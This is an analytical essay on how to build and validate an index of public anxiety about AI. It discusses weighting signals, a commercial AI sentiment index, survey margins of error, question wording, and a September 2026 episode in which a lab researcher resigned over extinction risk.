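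The builder can't measure ρ directly, because she would have to know how anxious people really are to calculate the signals' errors. A high correlation between the signals may mean that they all track anxiety well, or that they share errors. One practical check is to list what happened in the weeks of the composite's ten largest movements. If nearly every movement was caused by a single event that week, and some of those events were ordinary product launches, the signals probably share a good deal of error.

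Adding a signal can also make an index worse. Suppose page views have a correlation of 0.6 with true anxiety, and a builder averages them with three other standardised signals that are uncorrelated with anxiety, page views and each other. The composite's correlation with anxiety is 0.3, half that of page views alone.

### SentiSense's AI Sentiment index

SentiSense, which provides market data to investors, publishes a daily composite about AI and discloses enough detail for anyone to check the arithmetic. SentiSense's *Introducing AI Sentiment* (2026) announced the index in June 2026. Unlike the four-signal design, the index uses only one kind of signal, the tone of news and social media posts. A program scores each mention of 18 names, and the index is a weighted average on a scale from −100 to +100.

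SentiSense's *AI Sentiment Index* gives OpenAI, Anthropic and the general theme "artificial intelligence" a weight of 1.5 each, because they are the most central to the subject. AI products, chipmakers and the software company Palantir get 1.0 each. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon get 0.75 each, because only part of what people say about them concerns AI. The table shows how these weights applied on 19 August 2026, when the index stood at +13.32.

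| Group | Names counted | Weight per name | Share of total weight | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies and the general theme | 3 | 1.5 | 26% | 63% |
| AI products | 4 | 1.0 | 23% | 10% |
| Chipmakers and Palantir | 6 | 1.0 | 34% | 13% |
| Large technology companies | 4 | 0.75 | 17% | 14% |

The AI companies have the highest individual weights, but there are more chipmakers. The five chipmakers make up 29% of the index, more than OpenAI, Anthropic and the general theme together, so the number of names in each group partly offsets the weights. Individual mentions also have very unequal influence. The general theme had 7,299 mentions and Microsoft's Copilot had 52, so the average Copilot mention counted about 94 times as much as the average general-theme mention.

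On that day, the weights hardly mattered. Equal weights would have given +13.23, and weighting each name by its number of mentions would have given about +12.3. The choice of names mattered more. Google's Gemini scored +56.63, far above every other name, and without it the index would have been +10.69. That score may be correct, but Gemini is also a star sign and a cryptocurrency exchange, so a careful builder would read the posts behind it to check that they are about Google's Gemini.

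SentiSense excludes any name with fewer than 10 mentions in the previous five days. That threshold seems high enough. If the tone of individual mentions had a standard deviation of 50 points, the average of ten would typically be off by about 16, which would move the whole index by less than one point. The only name missing on 19 August was the chatbot Grok, which had no mentions. A gap in data collection is a more likely explanation than nobody mentioning a well-known product for five days.

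The five-day window is also meant to deal with weekends, when there is less news. A seven-day window would do this better because it always contains two weekend days, while a five-day window can contain none, one or two.

SentiSense is mostly careful about what it claims to measure. It describes the index as the tone of the conversation about AI and says it isn't a forecast or investment advice. SentiSense's *Methodology* says that its models have trouble with sarcasm and irony and were trained mainly on English text. But the launch post claims more when it calls the AI companies the clearest signal of "how people feel about AI itself". Tone towards OpenAI and Anthropic could be positive because their sales are growing, and that growth may be what worries a translator or a teacher.

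SentiSense's *Indexes* lists AI Sentiment at +23.34, or "Positive", on 29 October 2026. The company's Market Mood index, which mixes social media sentiment with several market signals, was 34.8 out of 100 that day, which it labels "Anxiety". These readings are compatible because AI Sentiment covers talk about AI, while Market Mood covers the stock market. But anyone who reversed the sign of AI Sentiment to measure public anxiety would have concluded that anxiety was low, in the same month that most US adults in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast.

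### The dispute over composite indicators

People who build indices for governments have argued for decades about whether to combine signals at all. The OECD calls the two camps "aggregators" and "non-aggregators". Aggregators think a single figure can capture something real and is the best way to get the press and politicians to pay attention. Non-aggregators would publish only the separate indicators, because they regard any set of weights as arbitrary.

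Andrea Saltelli, who worked on the handbook, set out the arguments for and against composite indicators in *Of apples and oranges* (2006), a talk based on his paper *Composite Indicators between Analysis and Advocacy* (2007). The arguments in favour are that composites summarise complicated subjects, help people tell a story with data, and win attention for a cause. He gives the example of Amartya Sen, the Nobel Prize-winning economist, who at first opposed composite indicators but changed his mind because the UN's Human Development Index put into practice his idea that development should be about what people are able to do and be. That index combines income, education and life expectancy, and gave governments an alternative to national income as a measure of progress.

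Saltelli also shows how the *Financial Times* turned a set of European economic indicators into a league table in 2004. Others may therefore combine the signals even if their publisher doesn't. If a ministry published only four separate lines about AI, a newspaper could add them up using its own weights and leave out the explanation.

A single number can hide a serious problem in one component, encourage simplistic conclusions, and let its makers choose weights that support a policy they already favour. Statisticians may also resent having years of careful data collection reduced to one figure of doubtful meaning.

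Some composites have a natural way to add unlike things. National income adds different goods at their market prices, and an index of greenhouse gases can use atmospheric chemistry to compare methane with carbon dioxide. Nobody has a comparable way to convert a fall in Nvidia's share price into visits to Wikipedia, so an AI anxiety index is among the hardest composites to defend.

How closely the parts agree also matters. The World Justice Project began publishing an overall score for its Rule of Law Index only after a 2012 audit found that one number could capture 81% of the variation in the index's eight main factors, according to slides from the European Commission. The slides also quote the economist Martin Ravallion on the World Bank's ranking of countries by ease of doing business. He thought only the top and bottom of the ranking looked reliable, and that the Bank should admit to huge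 uncertainty about the middle 80%.

The case for averaging is weaker for an AI anxiety index than for the Rule of Law Index, whose factors all describe how well a country's laws work. An AI anxiety index combines signals that measure different things. Their average is a convenient summary when all four signals agree. When they disagree, as in the two invented scares, the average leaves out who reacted, which is the most useful information.

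### Safer ways to publish a composite

Publishing the components beside the total solves much of this. A reader who sees 3.0, 0.5, 0.0 and 0.5 can tell that investors panicked and others didn't. IPSP's *On dashboards and indicators* (2026), a policy brief on alternatives to national income, argues that a single indicator and a dashboard should go together. It also recommends several indicators, each with its own dashboard, because people disagree about what matters. For AI, that might mean one index about jobs and another about extinction, each with signals suited to the subject.

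A builder should also show how much the result depends on her choices. She can calculate the composite under thousands of random sets of weights. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, the extinction scare scores higher than the economic scare in 65% of cases, so she should report that the two weeks are too close to rank. If she counts a rise in AI shares as fear, however, the extinction scare scores higher on all four signals, and therefore on the composite under any weights. In this example, the choice of direction matters more than the weights, and readers would learn this only if she published both versions.

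Rost reports tests of this kind for the Sentience Readiness Index. Moderate changes to the weights left the ranking almost the same, with a rank correlation above 0.99, and switching to a geometric mean gave 0.98. Repeating the scoring, which language models had done under human review, made more difference. The Netherlands' score ranged from about 30 to 50 out of 100 across runs. A builder who varied only the weights would have missed this largest source of uncertainty, so the baseline, the list of signals and the text-scoring program are worth varying too.

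The builder should write down the rules before she sees any results. These rules include each signal's direction, the baseline, the weights, the limits on extreme scores, the treatment of missing days and the formula for the 0–100 scale. If she doesn't set them in advance, she may be tempted to adjust a weight after a week in which the index "looked wrong", and over time the index will come to reflect her own impression of the public mood.

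Rules sometimes have to change, because a website closes or a contract expires. SentiSense, which gives shares letter grades, handles this fairly well. It numbers and dates each version of its formula, and in September 2026 it recalculated two weeks of grades after changing the weights. It didn't recalculate earlier grades after smaller changes in October, but users can tell from the dates where the breaks are. A builder who expects a change can also run the old and new versions side by side for a few months to see how much of any jump comes from the new rule.

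## Checking an index against surveys

To show that a composite index tracks worry, its builder has to compare it with what people say in surveys, because careful weighting isn't enough. The best comparison is a probability survey that uses the same question with a new sample each time. But survey questions about AI have their own faults, and an index can pass or fail depending on which question its builder picks.

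### Random samples and their errors

In a probability survey, the pollster draws phone numbers or addresses at random, so that every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac University calls random phone numbers, while Pew and AP-NORC recruit standing panels from random samples of households. The people behind an index's signals chose to trade, post or search. A random sample can go wrong too, because many of the people drawn refuse to answer, but the pollster can at least calculate how far chance might have moved the result:

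margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. The factor of 1.96 makes the margin wide enough that about 95 samples in 100 would give a share within it of the true one. If half of 1,000 people say they are worried, the margin is about ±3 points. The difference between two such polls contains the errors of both, so its margin is √2 times as large, or ±4.4 points. If the share who said they were worried rose from 50% to 54%, the two polls would not establish that public worry had changed.

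Real polls are less precise than this because pollsters give extra weight to groups with too few respondents, which raises the variance by a factor called the design effect. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for its survey of 1,320 adults, which widens the margin from 2.7 points to about 3.5. The table applies the same design effect to polls of other sizes.

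| People in each poll | Margin for one poll | Margin for the change between two | Same, with a design effect of 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±6.2 | ±8.0 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±4.4 | ±5.7 |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±3.1 | ±4.0 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | ±2.0 | ±2.5 |

Interviewing the same people twice makes estimates of change much more precise. Annenberg had interviewed 1,241 of its 1,320 respondents in the previous wave. If answers in the two waves have a correlation of 0.7, the margin of error for a change among 1,000 people drops from 4.4 points to 2.4, because someone who worries more than average usually does in both waves. But people who answer questions about AI every few months may start paying more attention to it.

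Many AI polls use volunteers instead. YouGov and Prolific keep large online panels that anyone can join, and pollsters weight the answers to match the population. The margin of error for such a poll is only correct if the weights have removed the effects of self-selection. This is a strong assumption for polls about AI, since people who fill in online surveys for money spend more time at a computer than most. Jones's daily survey recruits on Prolific, and only 412 of its 8,551 respondents (about 5%) were 65 or over, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. The bias distorts trends less than levels, provided the panel attracts the same kind of people throughout.

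### Prompted and unprompted answers

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to humanity, got a much lower figure with an open question. It asked 300 US adults on Prolific to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, published by late August 2026, reports that 34% mentioned AI, robots or computers.

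The dates, samples and questions all differ, so the whole 39-point gap can't be attributed to prompting. But there was a similar gap in April 2023, when both kinds of question were being asked. The Observatory's share was 12% that month, while YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 US adults were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race.

Asking people directly how concerned they are about extinction from AI makes worry look common, because it raises a subject that many of them hadn't been thinking about. The question is also ambiguous. One person may answer "very concerned" because extinction would be terrible, and another "not very concerned" because it is unlikely, even though they agree on both points.

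The open question errs in the other direction. Someone who is very worried about AI but considers nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change more probable counts as unaware. A person who isn't worried may also write "AI" just to complete the list of three. The answers show which dangers come to mind, so the Observatory describes them as a measure of awareness. Its author doesn't find the 34% very meaningful by itself, because some participants didn't take the questions seriously or contradicted themselves.

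The author puts more trust in the trend, which runs from 7% in December 2022 through 12%, 15% and 24% (in December 2025) to 34%. If each survey had 300 participants, the latest rise of ten points exceeds its margin of error of about seven, so it is probably real. The author also thinks the curve is steepening, but calls this more speculative. The figure rose about 5 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025, and has risen about 15 points a year since then. That difference of roughly 10 points a year is within its margin of error of about 13, so the acceleration could be due to chance.

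Answers to the two kinds of question have not moved together either. When YouGov (2023) repeated its question in November 2023, 43% were concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* summarises a late-2024 survey of 1,110 adults that found 36% on the same wording. Prompted concern about extinction therefore fell by ten points in about twenty months. The Observatory's figure rose slightly over the first year of that period, though by too little to rule out chance. An index that rose slightly in 2023 and 2024 would have matched the trend on the open question and contradicted the trend on the prompted one.

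### Levels differ more than changes do

Polls that ask how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe get very different results. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, in which 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters the following spring, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Registered voters differ from adults as a whole, and opinion may have shifted between the polls, but it seems unlikely that fear fell by half in seven months. Respondents may have taken "destroy humanity" to mean something less final than extinction.

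Offering a middle answer also lowers the figures. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* finds that most Americans call AI's present impact on society mixed, with 35% calling it negative and 10% positive. Without the "mixed" option, most of those people would have to pick a side. The figures depend just as much on which answers a newspaper counts as worried. In May 2026 YouGov (2026) asked Americans how worried they were about AI's effect on the jobs their families depend on. The four answers, from very worried to not worried at all, got 25%, 26%, 25% and 24%. A newspaper could truthfully report that about a quarter, half or three-quarters of Americans were worried.

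In November 2026 Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one, whatever the wording. But a weekly index also has to match changes in opinion, so its builder needs to know whether answers to different questions change together.

| Question | Pollster | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | Quinnipiac (in people's day-to-day lives) | 44% | 55% | +11 |
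| AI does more harm than good | Bentley University and Gallup | 31% | nearly 40% | about +8 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | Quinnipiac | 56% | 70% | +14 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | Bentley University and Gallup (over ten years) | 73% | 79% | +6 |

The harm figures come from Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) and Semafor, and the job figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and Gallup (2026). The two pollsters' harm figures differ by about 15 points but rose by similar amounts, while their job figures match only in the direction of change.

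*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans were still more concerned than excited in August 2026, a share that has hardly changed in Pew's surveys since 2023. Both of the other pollsters, and Jones, found that attitudes had clearly soured in the past year. Pew's question may miss an increase in intensity, because someone who was already more concerned than excited gives the same answer after becoming much more concerned. Questions on some topics can register even less change, because nearly everyone who could be persuaded already agrees. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten people in an AP-NORC poll want AI kept under human control, and 91% of Quinnipiac's respondents consider guardrails important.

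An index that stayed flat from 2025 to 2026 would agree with Pew, and one that rose would agree with Quinnipiac. A builder who looks at all the polls after calculating her index will almost always find one that supports it. She should therefore choose the question she wants to track, and the exact answers that count as worry, before calculating the index. Brookings describes a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies, but questions that pollsters repeat are much rarer. Our World in Data (2026) lists two YouGov trackers, each updated twice a year, among the few sources that show trends. Only one of them is about worry, and it covers whether working adults fear that their own work will be automated.

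### How AI ranks among other worries

In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or one in four of all voters, did not name AI. Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters don't care, since they may care a good deal and still put the price of food and their health insurance first.

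Extinction also ranks low among people's concerns about technology. In a March 2026 YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 84% for misinformation and 83% for personal privacy. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Surveys that cover many fears on one scale are the most useful here because, unlike polls about AI alone, they show where AI ranks among those fears. One example is Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which Liang and Lee used.

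An index builder has to choose between measuring how many people worry and measuring how much the worry matters to them. Behaviour may follow priorities more closely than stated concern. A father who tells an interviewer he is "somewhat concerned" about extinction is unlikely to search for it that evening, but may well search for his daughter's school. If behaviour does follow priorities, the builder should compare signals such as searches with a survey question about priorities, and a poor match with the 73% would not mean the index had failed.

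### Four tests

An index of public anxiety should move with the answers to the survey question its builder named in advance. Changes should be compared as well as levels, because any two series that rise for several years will correlate. Sampling error in the polls rules out a perfect match. If true worry varies from poll to poll with a standard deviation of 2 points, and sampling adds errors with a standard deviation of 1.6, then 61% of the variance in the poll results comes from differences in true worry. Even an index that tracked true worry perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.78 with the polls.

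It should also track worry better than plain interest in AI does. Her tool here is the partial correlation, which removes whatever a third series can account for:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) ÷ √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

Suppose an index has a correlation of 0.6 with surveyed worry about AI. An analyst might measure general interest in AI by counting searches for the names of popular chatbots. If general interest has a correlation of 0.8 with the index and 0.7 with worry, the partial correlation between the index and worry, controlling for general interest, is 0.09. The chatbot searches would then provide nearly all the information about worry that the index seemed to provide.

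An index builder also can't assume that the relation between interest in AI and worry about it stays stable. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In Annenberg's 2026 survey, heavy users were the less pessimistic group. The questions differ, but treating AI use as a sign of worry was well grounded in 2023 and no longer is.

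A useful index should predict the next survey better than the last survey does. Since 2023, anyone who guessed that Pew's next reading would equal its previous one has been wrong by two points at most, and sampling error alone could account for much of that. An index can clearly beat that guess only when opinion shifts, as it did between 2021 and 2023, when Pew's figure rose by 15 points. A fair comparison therefore has to include at least one such shift, and the index's builder can't arrange for one.

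Finally, the index should pass a test on data that its builder did not use to make it. The most convincing test is to fix the formula, publish a prediction and wait for the result. In June, Jones published a prediction for his own survey without using an index. He extended the downward trend to predict that average support for AI development would be +0.01 in December 2026, on a scale from −3 to +3. A builder who thinks her signals contain more information than a straight line could publish a rival forecast for the following month and see which is more accurate.

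### Twenty search terms and three Pew surveys

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, built one of the few search indices of AI that anyone has compared with a probability survey. They wanted to know whether AI patent publications help predict how the public responds to AI. To measure that response, they took monthly US Google Trends scores for twenty AI-related terms from 2014 to 2023, rescaled each term, and used the first principal component, which accounted for 58.8% of the variation.

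Rafe and Das checked the index against the share of Americans who told Pew that they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57 across the three available surveys. They call this a descriptive validation that gives the index "face validity", meaning that it looks reasonable.

Three points are too few to support even that. To see how often chance would do as well, one converts the correlation into a t-value:

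t = r√(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²) = 0.57 × 1 ÷ 0.82 = 0.69

With three points, a correlation of 0.57 has a p-value of about 0.61, meaning that two unrelated series would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 61% of the time. To pass the usual 5% threshold with three points, the correlation would have to exceed 0.997. A correlation of 0.57 would need about thirteen independent points to pass, which Pew, at roughly one survey a year, will not reach until the 2030s. Comparing changes instead of levels does not work here, because three surveys give only two changes, and the correlation between two pairs of numbers is always +1 or −1.

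Even a significant result would have been about awareness rather than anxiety, and Rafe and Das don't claim otherwise. They describe their component as "a broad public AI salience factor", meaning attention. An index designed to capture general interest can't pass a test of whether it measures more than that.

The paper tested predictions of the index itself, not of a survey. For 2023, its model's typical error was 0.295, 8% lower than the 0.320 for a forecast from the previous month's value. The 95% interval for the model's error runs from 0.222 to 0.372, so twelve months of data can't establish an improvement. A simpler model that also used patents did equally well.

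Their treatment of new data is the part worth copying. They calculated the averages, scaling and weights only from the months before the test period, then applied them unchanged to the months that followed. Many builders calculate these from the whole series, so earlier values of the index depend on later data, and the index appears to perform better than it would have at the time.

### The week of 8 September 2026

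On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. According to Ali (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Such estimates, known as P(doom), had circulated mainly among people who follow AI closely, but within days one was in the mainstream news.

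An index of public anxiety is meant to measure weeks like this one, but most of its inputs for the week are missing, although the underlying records exist.

| Signal | Known for that week | What a builder would have to retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 104 million views of Coxon's thread by 9 September, 169 million by 13 September | The number of posts about AI, the share that express fear, and the same figures for August |
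| Wikipedia page views | No figures | Daily human views of the articles on AI risk, with redirects, by language |
| Web searches | No figures | Google Trends scores for phrases chosen before September |
| Prediction markets | No figures | Daily prices and trading volume for contracts on AI disasters |
| Share prices | No figures | Abnormal returns on a list of companies fixed before September |

The two counts of views come from Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, and from paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. Paddo adds that the total was 28 times the total for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, which implies about six million views for Leike. More than 60% of the views came by the end of the first full day. These figures are strong evidence of attention, but a view means only that the post appeared on a screen. One person can account for several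 views, many readers live outside the United States, and the count includes people who thought Coxon was being ridiculous.

Some of the missing signals would be hard to interpret even if the data were available. Anthropic had no share price until November. The February sell-off followed a story about specific industries, whereas investors have no obvious company to sell after a warning about extinction. Hubinger's estimate was a forecast, so a rise in a contract's price after it might only mean that traders had copied him.

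Many polls came out that month, and most of the coverage made them sound alarming. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September. The same day, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a Politico poll. Its summary describes people who believe that AI could destroy humanity, which is an expectation, and only the headline mentions terror. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. None of these reports gives earlier results for the same question, so they can't show a rise.

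Joining different polls into one series can produce a false rise or fall, depending on which polls the writer picks, because they put different questions to different samples. Jain's early June poll found 27% expecting extinction, and the September poll found 63% fearing the end of humanity, which would suggest that fear more than doubled over the summer. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 71% for an Economist/YouGov poll in May, and AP-NORC found 64% in October, which would suggest that unease declined.

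Only two comparisons use the same question wording each time. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share who expected more harm went from 55% to 53%, well within sampling error. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending the human race rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

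Neither comparison isolates the change during that week. Quinnipiac's readings are six months apart, and a fall over the summer followed by a jump in September would look the same as no change. Its question is also about daily life, and someone can become much more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make daily life worse. YouGov's comparison covers three years, in which many other things happened. The Existential Risk Observatory had already recorded its rise to 34% before Coxon resigned, and its author attributes the rise to a "rogue AI summer" of incidents and media coverage. The titles of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* both describe a rise, and the British article presents its findings as a response to that week's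 warnings. These polls make a rise in worry more plausible, but confirming it would require a reading from early September for comparison.

The evidence therefore suggests that attention surged sharply, with no visible change in how Americans expect AI to affect their daily lives. It doesn't settle whether fear of extinction rose that week. Totals can also hide the split between liberals and conservatives. If liberals become more worried and conservatives don't, the national average will rise slightly, which describes neither group, and page views can't show the split.

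Retrieving the missing data could still help distinguish brief curiosity from longer-lasting fear. If the episode mostly made people curious, searches and page views should have jumped and returned to normal within two or three weeks, while survey results followed their earlier trend. If it frightened people for longer, searches for specific worries should have stayed high, and support for AI development in Jones's daily survey should have dropped below its existing trend. His system was due to run until at least June 2027, so it should have responses from before and after 8 September. Comparing the four weeks before with the four weeks after, with about 308 people in each period, could detect a shift of roughly 0.26 points on his scale. Support had been falling by about a point a year, so the episode would have to lower it by about as much as three months of ordinary decline to be detectable.

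### Asking a few people every day

Jones first ran a weekly survey by hand, from 2020 to 2022. In 82 weeks, the average never fell to the opposing side of the scale. He started a daily version in April 2024 that runs automatically, and anyone can download the code and the anonymous answers.

The frequent readings let Jones date changes more precisely than a yearly poll could. Republicans' support for AI development overtook Democrats' in December 2024, and support has fallen faster among younger respondents than among older ones. The survey also invites people to explain their answer, and 5,965 of the 8,551 did. They increasingly mention water and electricity, with the odds of such a mention rising about sixfold each year. Forum posts can also reveal a new worry, but Jones knows roughly who his respondents are and how many did not mention it.

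The margin he reports for the average of the last thirty days, about ±0.05 points, looks too small. His comparison of men and women implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6, which should give a margin of about ±0.18 for 330 answers. The fall in support from 0.99 to 0.46 is far too large to be chance under either margin, but an index builder who relied on the narrower one would mistake ordinary monthly variation for real change.

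To serve as a benchmark for anxiety, the system would need a question about worry and a larger sample. Ideally the question would use the wording of a large probability survey, so that the results could be compared. Each answer costs Jones about 40 cents with platform fees, or $1,600 a year for eleven people a day. At the same price, 140 people a day would cost about $20,000 a year and give 980 answers a week, with a weekly margin of error of about ±3 points before any weighting. Many organisations that could afford to build and maintain a composite index could also afford this. The respondents would still all be Prolific users, so the measured level of worry would need correcting whenever a probability survey came out.

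Commercial pollsters have become fast too. On 10 September, two days after Coxon's posts, YouGov asked people in Britain whether it was realistic to think that AI might end all human life. The company advertises custom surveys with results in 24 hours. It also sells answers from simulated respondents, called "AI twins", with real panellists available to check them. Simulated answers are a proxy, so they would have to pass the same tests as a search index before anyone used them to measure fear.

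### Filling the gaps between polls

A proxy doesn't have to replace surveys to be worth having. It can adjust the latest survey result until the next one arrives:

estimate = last survey result + b × change in the index since then

The coefficient b is how many points worry has usually changed when the index rose by one unit. If b is 2 and the index has risen by 1.5, the estimate goes up by 3 points. To find b, the builder needs a long run of surveys and index values from the same weeks, so she can't use the index this way until the frequent survey has been running for some time. If b is close to zero, the index adds almost nothing to the estimate.

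An analyst who also has a small weekly survey can combine it with the estimate from the last big poll and the index, weighting each in inverse proportion to its error variance. The more people the survey includes, the less weight the index-based estimate gets. Suppose that estimate puts the share of people who are worried at 53%, with a typical error of 3 points, and this week's survey gives 60%. With 77 respondents, the survey's typical error is 5.7 points, so it gets 22% of the weight and the combined figure is 54.5%. With 980 respondents, its typical error is 1.6 points, so it gets 78% of the weight and the combined figure is 58.5%.

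The index is useful to the extent that it reduces the error in the 53% figure. Flu searches reduced the corresponding error by a quarter, and the Reddit indicator reduced it by about 1%. Nobody has published an equivalent result for worry about AI.

Proxies can also help an index builder decide when to run a poll. Posts and page views respond within hours, so the builder could keep a questionnaire ready, interview a panel every month, and return to the same people as soon as the index jumps. That would have provided the missing readings from before and after the event on 9 September 2026. The builder should also run the questionnaire in a few ordinary weeks chosen at random, because surveys run only after spikes can't show how often worry rises while the index stays flat.
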